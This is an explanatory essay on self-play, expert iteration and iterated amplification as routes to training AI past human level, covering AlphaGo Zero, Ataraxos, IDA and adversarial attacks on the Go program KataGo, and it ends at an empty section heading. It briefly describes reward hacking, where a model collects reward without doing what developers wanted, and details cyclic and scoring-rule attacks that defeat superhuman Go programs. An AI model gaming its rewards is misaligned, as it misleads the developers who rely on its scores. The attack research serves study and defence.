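# Self-play and amplification loops: can an AI train itself past human level without new human data?

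## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Self-play and amplification loops are methods of training an AI system on its own output. The system uses extra computation to find better moves or answers than it would give immediately, and training then adjusts it to give those better outputs directly. Researchers developed the best-known versions for board games. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use related methods to teach their models mathematics, programming and other skills.

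A language model gets most of its knowledge by imitating text that people wrote, so it would seem to be limited by what people can do. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) argues that human expert data may impose a ceiling on the systems that learn from it, while a system that learns from its own experience can in principle go higher. AlphaGo Zero, the program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, began with random moves, learned only from games against itself and became far stronger than any human. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, described it as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But Go is one game with fixed rules. Whether a general model at roughly human level could improve in the same way, without new human examples, is a much harder question.

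### Policies, pretraining and reinforcement learning

A policy is the part of a system that maps a situation to a choice. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) defines it as a probability distribution over the actions available in a state, written π(a|s). In Go, the state is the board and the action is a move. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is what comes next, so the policy is the model itself. A policy's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts.

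Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict each next fragment of a vast body of text, most of it written by people. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, averaged over the text. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. Pretraining produces a base model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, some procedure gives each attempt a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more probable. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants, among other things.

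The pretraining loss explains why there might be a ceiling. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the people who wrote the text, mistakes included. If people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, a perfect imitator that answers in the same proportions is also right 70 percent of the time. The ceiling is not strict, because one model imitates millions of writers and can hold more facts than any of them. But the loss does not reward an answer for being better than the one a person would have written.

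Reinforcement learning drops the requirement to match people, and a great deal then depends on where the reward comes from. The checker is whatever decides that an output is good: the rules of a game, a set of tests for a computer program, a person, or a second neural network that learned to predict people's ratings. A checker is exact if it applies a formal rule mechanically. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a language model on its own attempts and rewards it when an automatic check finds the answer correct. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. For a problem x and an answer y, the method maximises the average of

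v(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where v is the result of the check, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The other term is a penalty. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally a copy from before this stage, and β sets the price of moving.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the kinds of task that suit RLVR: mathematics, program code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games. As the same guide acknowledges, a program can pass every test and still be wrong because the tests were weak. An exact checker applies its rule without error, but people chose the rule, and it may not capture what they wanted. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore overstates the method's benefits when it says that RLVR effectively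 eliminates reward hacking, the failure in which a model collects reward without doing what its developers wanted.

### The loop

Amplification means spending more computation to get better outputs than the policy gives directly. For example, if the 70-percent imitator answers the yes-or-no question 25 times, with each answer drawn independently, the majority answer is right about 98 percent of the time. This takes 25 times the computation but does not change the model.

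Distillation then trains a model to produce the same output directly, without the extra computation. Once the model has learned to reproduce the majority answer, it gets the question right about 98 percent of the time in a single try.

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, described AlphaGo Zero in these terms. The amplification step was a tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations (1,600 simulations for each move) and uses the network's initial estimates to choose which ones to explore. The network was then trained to predict the result of the search without running it. A better network improved the search, which gave the network a new target to train on. Christiano suggested that, outside Go, a question-answering model could split a question into parts and answer each separately, or a model could run many times on the same workspace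 to "think longer" about a problem.

People improve in a similar way, as Anthony and colleagues point out. Suppose a chess player loses a game, then spends an hour at home studying the position she misjudged. She works through replies she had no time to consider at the board and finds the move she should have played. After enough evenings like this, she sees moves of that kind at a glance. Her next hour of analysis starts from better first guesses, so she gets further in the same time. This helps only if her conclusions are correct. If she wrongly decides that a bad move is good, she will play it faster next time, until she loses enough games to notice the mistake.

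Anthony and colleagues called the machine version expert iteration. A search guided by the policy finds better moves, the policy learns to imitate them, and the cycle repeats. Expert iteration is often combined with self-play, in which the system supplies its own opponent or, in a broader sense, its own problems. It can also run without self-play, for instance on an existing set of puzzles.

On their account, how fast expert iteration learns depends on the gap between the policy and its amplified version, which limits what one round can teach, and on how much of that gap training closes. Roughly, if the policy has strength a, the gap is g and training closes a share f of it, the next round starts from a + f·g. Progress stops when f or g reaches zero. In Christiano's terms, the loop converges towards a fixed point, where amplifying the policy no longer changes what it does. The voting example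 reaches this point almost at once. The model is right 98 percent of the time after one round and practically always after two, so more voting adds nothing.

Taking the majority answer can also make results worse. On a yes-or-no question that people get right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 25 answers is right about 15 percent of the time, and distillation would train the model to repeat the popular error. A reliable checker can pick out a correct answer even when most answers are wrong. A model that solves a hard problem in one attempt out of a hundred has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution in a hundred attempts, and the checker can select that solution for training.

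### What "without new human data" and "fixed scale" mean

The claim that a system improved "without human data" can mean three things. The strictest is that the system never learns from human examples, which rules out any language model pretrained on human text. AlphaGo Zero qualifies because Silver and colleagues gave it no human games and no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

A weaker reading is that no human data enters after pretraining. The model starts with the human knowledge it gained in pretraining, then learns from its own outputs, with no further examples, labels or judgements from people. This is the natural reading for a language model, so "new human data" means whatever people add once the loop has started.

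Under the remaining reading, people may supply rules or tests, but not demonstrations of how to satisfy them. People wrote the rules of Go, for example, and have to write the tests that a program must pass. The distinction matters because ordinary RLVR often counts as training without new human data only in this sense. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes the training set as a collection of prompts, each with its own verification function. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, every question comes with a reference answer. If people wrote those questions and answers for the training, they still supplied a small amount of new data.

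Fixed scale means that the number of parameters stays constant during training, though their values change. Silver and colleagues kept the size of AlphaGo Zero's network constant within each of two training runs, but the later run started again from random play with a network that had twice as many main layers. The computation spent on training, the amount of data the model generates for itself, and the computation spent on each answer may all grow.

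A model may be far stronger when it searches for an hour before answering than when it answers at once, even though it has the same number of parameters. A claim that a model of fixed size has passed human level should therefore specify how much computation the model is allowed to use when it answers.

### What counts as human level

AlphaGo Zero plays Go far above human level but cannot do anything else. For a general model, "human level" more often refers to an average over many tasks. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) treats performance, in its simplest form, as a single score, which may be an aggregate over tasks. A model that is excellent at algebra but poor at planning an experiment can still score above the human average. That average also depends on which tasks are included and on whether the people in the comparison are typical adults or leading specialists.

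A tougher standard is performance against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses. A system that beats every ordinary opponent may still have a blind spot, because none of them has happened to reach the situations that expose it. A program can therefore have a superhuman record against people and still lose to someone who has studied it. The title of a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, reflects this distinction.

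An argument about passing human level can go wrong if it switches from one of these meanings to another. Self-play succeeded in Go, which is a single task. The model that people worry or hope about is at human level across many tasks, and it would have to improve at most of them, or at least at the ones that matter.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that such a model could climb further on its own runs as follows.

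1. Amplification yields better outputs than the model gives directly.
2. A model of the same size can absorb much of the gain.
3. The checker stays right beyond human ability.
4. Suitable problems keep coming.
5. The gains reach open-ended research, meaning work in which the question, the method and the standard of success are partly for the researcher to choose, and in which results may take long to judge.

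Therefore, training can carry a human-level model of fixed size past human level without new human data.

Premises 1 and 2 correspond to the two quantities that Anthony and colleagues identified. Both premises have to hold round after round, but not forever. If each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain approaches twice that of the first round, and the loop levels off. The conclusion still holds if the loop levels off above human level, so evidence that a loop has a limit doesn't refute the argument unless it also shows that the limit is no higher than human level.

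Schaul reaches a similar list through a more abstract argument. Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system, one that takes in no information from outside, can master any capability it is meant to acquire if three conditions hold: its feedback is informative and matches what an outside observer really wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. Feedback corresponds roughly to premise 3 and coverage to premise 4. The two arguments differ on capacity. Schaul mostly sets it aside because memory and computing power may keep growing, but a model of fixed size cannot use more memory for parameters, so premise 2 needs its own defence. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* is also a position paper, and it argues for the conditions without testing them. Its worked example is an agent that proves theorems and has its proofs verified by a proof checker,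 which Schaul acknowledges avoids most of the difficulty about feedback.

Premises 3 and 4 are harder to satisfy for a language model than for Go. The rules of Go determine the winner of a game between two superhuman players as reliably as between two beginners, and an opponent that improves in step with the player keeps the games instructive. With a language model, a person or a learned judge may fail to recognise an answer that is better than any they could have produced, and a fixed list of problems stops teaching much once the model can solve them all. Even if the first four premises held wherever exact checkers exist, the result might be a model that is superb at mathematics and programming but has ordinary judgement about which questions deserve an answer. Getting from there to a model that is past human level in general depends on premise 5, which has no counterpart in Go.

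The argument bears on proposals to hold AI near human level while researchers study alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company favours perplexity as a shared measure. If all five premises hold, a cap on model size or on new human data would not keep a model near human level. Neither would a cap on pretraining loss alone, because, as Kaplan notes, that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

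## Games: expert iteration, AlphaGo Zero and the weak spots self-play leaves

Board games give the best evidence for the first two premises, that amplification beats the policy it starts from and that a network of constant size can absorb much of the gain. Anthony and colleagues measured these two effects separately in Hex, where players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, the other tries to connect the left edge to the right, and completing either connection blocks the other.

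### Expert iteration in Hex

Expert iteration combines an apprentice, a neural network that picks a move immediately, with an expert, a tree search that takes much longer. Each round runs as follows.

1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, and the program takes a sample of positions from them.
2. The expert searches each position and records how strongly it favours each move.
3. Training fits a new apprentice to those records, so that it predicts the expert's preferences from the position alone.
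4. The new apprentice guides the search from then on, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

The positions come from the apprentice's own games because those resemble the positions it will face when it plays.

The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. A simulation starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree. When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position, finishes the game with random moves and passes the result back to every move on the path. At each step it follows the move with the highest score,

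r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c · √(log n(s) / n(s, a))

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through position s, n(s, a) is the number of those that continued with move a, and r(s, a) is the sum of their results. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. In these experiments, the program runs 10,000 simulations and then plays the move with the most visits.

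The apprentice guides the search through an extra term, w · π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1), which steers early simulations toward moves the network rates highly. The term shrinks as a move's visits accumulate, so simulation results come to outweigh a poor first estimate.

Anthony and colleagues got a better player by training the apprentice to predict the share of visits each move received, rather than the move the expert chose. The two versions predicted the expert's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger (a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four). Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can ignore the difference and focus on positions where a mistake matters more.

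The first round of the loop shows both controlling quantities. Anthony and colleagues trained an apprentice on 400,000 positions from plain search, which has no network guiding it. The apprentice, choosing moves without any search, then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, so training had closed the whole gap. When they used the same apprentice to guide the search, the guided search won 97 percent of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but the lost speed mattered little, because plain search with twice as many simulations beats ordinary plain search only 56 percent of the time. By the usual Elo formula, guidance was worth about 600 points and doubling the simulations about 40. The expert was again well ahead of the apprentice, so the next apprentice could learn from it.

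With more rounds, apprentices playing without search overtook experts from earlier in training. The final program, which started with no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules, won 75.3 percent of games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. Its win rate fell to 59.3 percent when MoHex had ten times as many iterations. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. The games used a 9 × 9 board, smaller than the usual tournament size, and a newer MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11 × 11 board, was not available to play. No people took part, so the experiment did not directly test whether the program reached human level, but the program was still improving when training stopped.

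Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, an older method that uses no expert. In REINFORCE, the network plays without looking ahead, and training makes the moves from games it won more probable. When both methods started from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved in every round.

### AlphaGo Zero

Silver and colleagues independently developed the same algorithm and applied it to Go, using about 100,000 times as much training computation by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. Their network takes in the board and its recent history and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The second, v, is a single number that forecasts the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

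Having v allowed them to drop the random playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and v takes the place of a finished game. Each move in the tree stores a visit count N, the average Q of all the evaluations found beyond it, and the prior P that the network first gave it. A simulation always follows the move with the highest Q + U, where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

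and the sum runs over all the moves b available in that position. Q favours moves that have turned out well. U favours moves that the network liked and the search has so far neglected.

For example, suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that c = 1. Suppose also that every visit to A returns a value of 0.1 and every visit to B returns 0.5, although in a real search these values shift as the tree grows. An unvisited move has Q = 0. In the first simulation all three scores are zero, so we break the tie by choosing the move with the highest prior.

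| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | A |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | A |
| 3 | 0.383 | 0.424 | 0.141 | B |
| 4 | 0.446 | 0.760 | 0.173 | B |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.200 | B |
| 6 | 0.547 | 0.668 | 0.224 | B |
| 7 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.245 | B |
| 8 | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.265 | B |
| 9 | 0.666 | 0.621 | 0.283 | A |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.300 | B |

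In the third simulation, for instance, A has two visits and B has none. A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 3 = 0.383 and B scores 0 + 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.424, so the search tries B, which turns out to be good. After ten simulations A has three visits, B seven and C none. The network gave A twice the probability of B, but the search has visited B more than twice as often as A. C's score rises while it goes unvisited, and within forty simulations C gets a visit too.

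The visit counts become the training target. The search assigns each move a probability π proportional to N^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. At τ = 1 the targets here are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. AlphaGo Zero also picked its own moves from these probabilities for the first 30 moves of each training game, to get variety, and afterwards played the most visited move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

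l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the final result of the game, +1 or −1 for the player to move. (This c is a different constant from the one in the search rule.) If v was 0.2 in the example and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. The second is about 1.00, and it falls to 0.61 as the network's probabilities approach 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The third discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent the network from merely memorising its training games.

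The first two terms draw on different sources of information. The target for p comes from the search, which depends on the network, so an error there could in principle sustain itself. But the target for v is the result of the game, which the rules determine. If the network overrates some kind of position, each loss from such a position will contradict v, as long as such positions come up in its games.

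To make unusual positions more likely, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors of the first move in each search. They also required each new version of the network to win more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best version so far before it could generate training games.

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted about three days. The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself, searching for about 0.4 seconds before each move. Its network stayed the same size throughout. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI processors against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

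Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. It was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting human professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. This is a direct test of the argument that imitation has a ceiling, and the result supports it, since the network that predicted human moves better ended up the weaker player.

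The second run used a larger network, also of fixed size, and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master used almost the same algorithm as Zero but was first trained on human games. That doesn't prove the human games held it back, because Master also relied on features its programmers had designed by hand.

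The bottom row matters more for the argument. Search added 2,130 points to the network's rating. Without it, the network rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using its own search. Distillation had therefore taken the network from random play to roughly that level, but the network still played far better with search, and the superhuman results came from the two together.

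DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method to learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go.

### Ataraxos and hidden information

Unlike Go and chess, where both players see everything, the board wargame Stratego hides most of the important information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's identity is revealed only when it fights. For years neither search nor self-play could handle this. DeepNash, a well-funded attempt by DeepMind, used no search. It reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform (DeepMind, 2022), but the best humans remained ahead.

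In games with hidden information, the value of a move depends on what the opponent can infer from it. A player who attacks only with strong pieces reveals which pieces are strong, so good play requires bluffing at random and in the right proportions. Self-play can then cycle without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a policy that favours rock trains its successor to play paper, which in turn trains the next to play scissors.

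Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, damped this cycle. Their program, Ataraxos, starts without any human games and learns by playing itself, raising the probability of moves that lead to wins. A penalty pulls the policy back towards random play, and other limits control how far each update can move it. The penalty and the updates are both large early in training and shrink together later. When Sokota and colleagues relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast but lost its variety, after which it could learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

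Ataraxos also searches during a match. A separate network, trained on the program's own games, predicts the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces and generates many plausible versions of the board. The program plays each candidate move forward on these boards, up to 40 moves deep, averages the evaluations and makes one more small adjustment to its policy for that decision alone. The search took about 1.26 seconds per move.

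Ataraxos chose its training moves straight from its networks, without search, and never distilled the results of its search back into them, so it is not quite expert iteration. It is strong evidence that self-play can pass human level when the game has an exact result, but weaker evidence for the cycle of amplifying and distilling.

The main training run used 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, for a week and produced 163 million finished games. The network that guesses hidden pieces took another four days to train on four chips. The total cost was a few thousand dollars. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the main run used about a five-hundredth of the computation DeepNash needed and a thirtieth of the games.

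Over three weeks, the Stratego program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could probe for a weakness and return to it. He earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. *Nature* published the work in 2026, as Российская газета's *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026) reported.

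The same techniques produced a program that won all four of its 50-game series against leading players of Barrage, a faster Stratego variant with eight pieces a side. Programs built with them also set new records among programs in the cooperative card game Hanabi and beat the best existing programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that pits one player against two. At about the same time, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) presented Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. However, the advances they describe are in search.

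### The weak spots

Niemeijer had three weeks to find a flaw in Ataraxos. But KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, was in public use for years before anyone exploited a flaw in it, even though professionals and enthusiasts studied its play every day. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the flaw by training a second program solely to beat KataGo, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

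The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters, and during games it could only place stones or pass. The attacker's own network started from random values, so Wang and colleagues trained it first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

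The first attack Wang and colleagues found did little more than exploit a technicality in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass, ending the game, when a strict count of the board favoured the attacker, and it won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. They blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained a new attacker against the patched program.

The second attack, the cyclic attack, exposes a more fundamental weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, and KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring. The attacker then closes in on the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses one move before the attacker captures the ring.

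The cyclic attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo evaluated 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues judge it much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Although KataGo beats the best professionals, the attacker that beats it is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

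A person can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the study, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other players have since repeated the attack against several Go programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier project by Timbers and colleagues, which trained an attacker that won 65 percent of games against a replica of AlphaZero with a modest amount of search.

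Extra search helped KataGo only a little because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe when it will be captured, looking further ahead mostly repeats the error until the search reaches the capture. Amplification corrects errors that show up in a move's consequences, which here were often too far ahead for the search to reach.

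### Attempts to repair them

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a small fraction of its self-play training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. A version released in May 2023, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 percent of games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it learned a variation of the attack and recovered much of its success.

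Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence more thoroughly and added two of their own. First, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. Second, they trained a new Go program built around a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining small local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

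| Program under attack | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
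| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | New cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer program | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

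The defences helped in that attacks on the repaired programs usually needed more training for each win, and several won less often when KataGo searched more positions. The new attacker that won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move won only 4 percent at 4,096. The December 2023 version of KataGo lost 65 percent of games at 4,096 positions and 27 percent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. Even so, every defended program lost most of its games to some newly trained attacker at a setting that Tseng and colleagues consider at or above top human level. The attackers often needed only a small share of the computation used to train their targets. The "gift" attack was of a new type, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and the rule against repeating a position then barred it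 from taking stones back.

People easily recognize the variations on the cyclic attack, and Tseng and colleagues say that anyone can teach a novice to defend against them. KataGo's network seems to learn each variation separately, without learning the general principle that a ring of stones, like any other group, needs an escape.

With the type of network ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, though they don't exclude a general weakness of deep learning. An opponent with the same network has the same blind spot, so it doesn't set up rings to capture them. Such positions therefore rarely arise, and the errors in v go uncorrected. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, self-play stops far short of that, at a policy that holds up against opponents like itself.

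The Go attacks count against the fourth of the five premises, the supply of suitable problems, but not against the third, because the rules scored every one of these games correctly. One repair relied on new human data, since KataGo's developer added positions that came partly from him and partly from players who had found new versions of the trick online. The nine rounds of attack and defence needed no new human data, because a trained program supplied the attacks, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that finding attacks with less computation, or training against a varied population of opponents, might eventually close the gap.

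By 2026 at least one top professional knew the trick. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing as if they barely knew the game, even after giving the program nine stones. He added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this method. Nobody has tested that claim, but his description of the method matches what Pelrine did.

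A match in July 2026 better shows how far ahead KataGo is in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. According to 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding solid territory, with no sign of a cyclic trap. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) reports that he had five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, ran on four consumer graphics cards and could not compute during his turns. KataGo remains well above human level on these terms, but a very strong human who trains with such programs every day can get within about two stones of it.

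Small games allow a stricter test, because a computer can work out the perfect move in every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained AlphaZero on two of them, Connect Four and Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a grid and the one left with the poisoned square loses. It found strong play in both, but also decisive early mistakes where winning depended on preserving some property of the position over many moves. Although these are only two small games, they show the same pattern as Go, even without an attacker, in that self-play reaches a high level but stops short of perfect play. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that self-play programs for simplified poker and other small games do badly when an adversary removes their most important moves, and that further training does not restore their performance. This is weaker evidence, because an opponent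 in a real game cannot remove the other side's moves.

### Why games suit the loop

Games have exact rules that settle which moves are legal, what position follows from each and who has won, but AlphaGo Zero's designers still had to choose how to score Go. Human scoring conventions leave the result unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the program trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, a version for computers that gives an exact score to any final position. KataGo trained under the same rules, and the passing attack exploited them to win games that a human referee would have awarded to KataGo, because the referee would treat the attacker's scattered stones as dead.

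A program can also play out a line of moves, see where it leads and start again with very little computation. Sokota and colleagues wrote Stratego software designed to make roughly 10 million board updates per second, and without such speed a university group could not have produced 163 million games in a week. They claim only that their methods should carry over to decisions for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Most decisions in business, medicine or politics have no such simulator, and a mistake in the real world does harm and cannot be undone.

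Every finished game has a definite result, which comes soon enough to learn from. A single game of Stratego involves a good deal of luck, but the winner is still clear, and the luck averages out over millions of games.

Finally, self-play supplies an opponent of matching strength. Two random players each win about half their games, as do two superhuman ones, and results reveal the most about the quality of the moves when the players are evenly matched. Wang and colleagues didn't have this advantage when they trained their attacker, which started out playing random moves, to beat a program far above human level. It would have lost almost every game and had little to learn from, so they had it beat a series of weaker KataGos first.

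## Amplify-then-distill training for general tasks

Most tasks outside games have no list of legal moves for a tree search to explore. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed replacing the search with many calls to the model itself, to split a question or to think for longer. The method, which became known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is the main attempt to make the first premise, that amplification works, hold without a game to search.

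### One question, two rounds

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses this case because direct training would work badly on it. Human judgements of such designs may be far from the best possible, and the real results take about ten years to arrive. The figures below are invented. At the start, a person works with a model that can answer only simple questions.

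In the first round, the person wants to know which design is cheaper to build. In four calls, she asks the model for the length of each design and the usual cost per kilometre of its type. Design A is a 20 km tram line at $100 million per kilometre, and design B is a 26 km busway at $60 million per kilometre. She multiplies and finds that A costs $2.00 billion and B $1.56 billion, so B is $440 million cheaper. Training on many questions like this teaches the model to give the final answer in one call, without her doing the arithmetic. Other questions in the same round teach it to forecast passenger numbers and list risks.

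In the second round, she asks which design the city should choose. She asks three smaller questions and learns that B is $440 million cheaper, that A would carry 30,000 more trips a day, and that A crosses an old bridge that may need rebuilding. She picks A because she decides the extra trips justify the money and the risk. Training then teaches the model to make that kind of decision in one call.

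The second round took three calls. Without the first round's training, each of the three answers would have needed about four calls. If every round splits questions four ways, after five rounds a single call replaces about a thousand calls to the original model. Christiano and colleagues describe the ideal end result as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

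### Why Christiano hoped it would preserve alignment

The model in this example also learned how the person weighs money against convenience, although nobody wrote that down as a rule. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is hard to write one that captures what people care about. In IDA, what the person cares about is implicit in the questions she asks and how she combines the answers.

Christiano argued that if one amplification step makes a model more capable without changing its goals, many steps could produce a model that is both very capable and aligned. Tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would fail this condition. Thinking for longer might meet it, provided the model's initial goals are close enough to the right ones.

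Critics objected that a system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole. A thousand honest clerks who each handle one slip of paper can carry out a plan that none of them understands. Christiano accepted this and relied on the narrower claim that some ways of combining the parts add ability without also starting a search for whatever scores best.

Distillation adds a further risk because the trained model only approximates the amplified one. AlexMennen (2018) argues in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that the loop can work only if each round of amplification adds more ability and more alignment than distillation loses, and if distillation introduces no faults that the next amplification cannot correct. AlphaGo Zero met this condition because further play corrected its network's mistaken ratings of positions.

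Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) still needs new human data, because a person splits questions into subquestions and each split is new data. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable model could take over finding useful subquestions. Until one does, IDA only reduces the need for human data.

### The 2018 experiments

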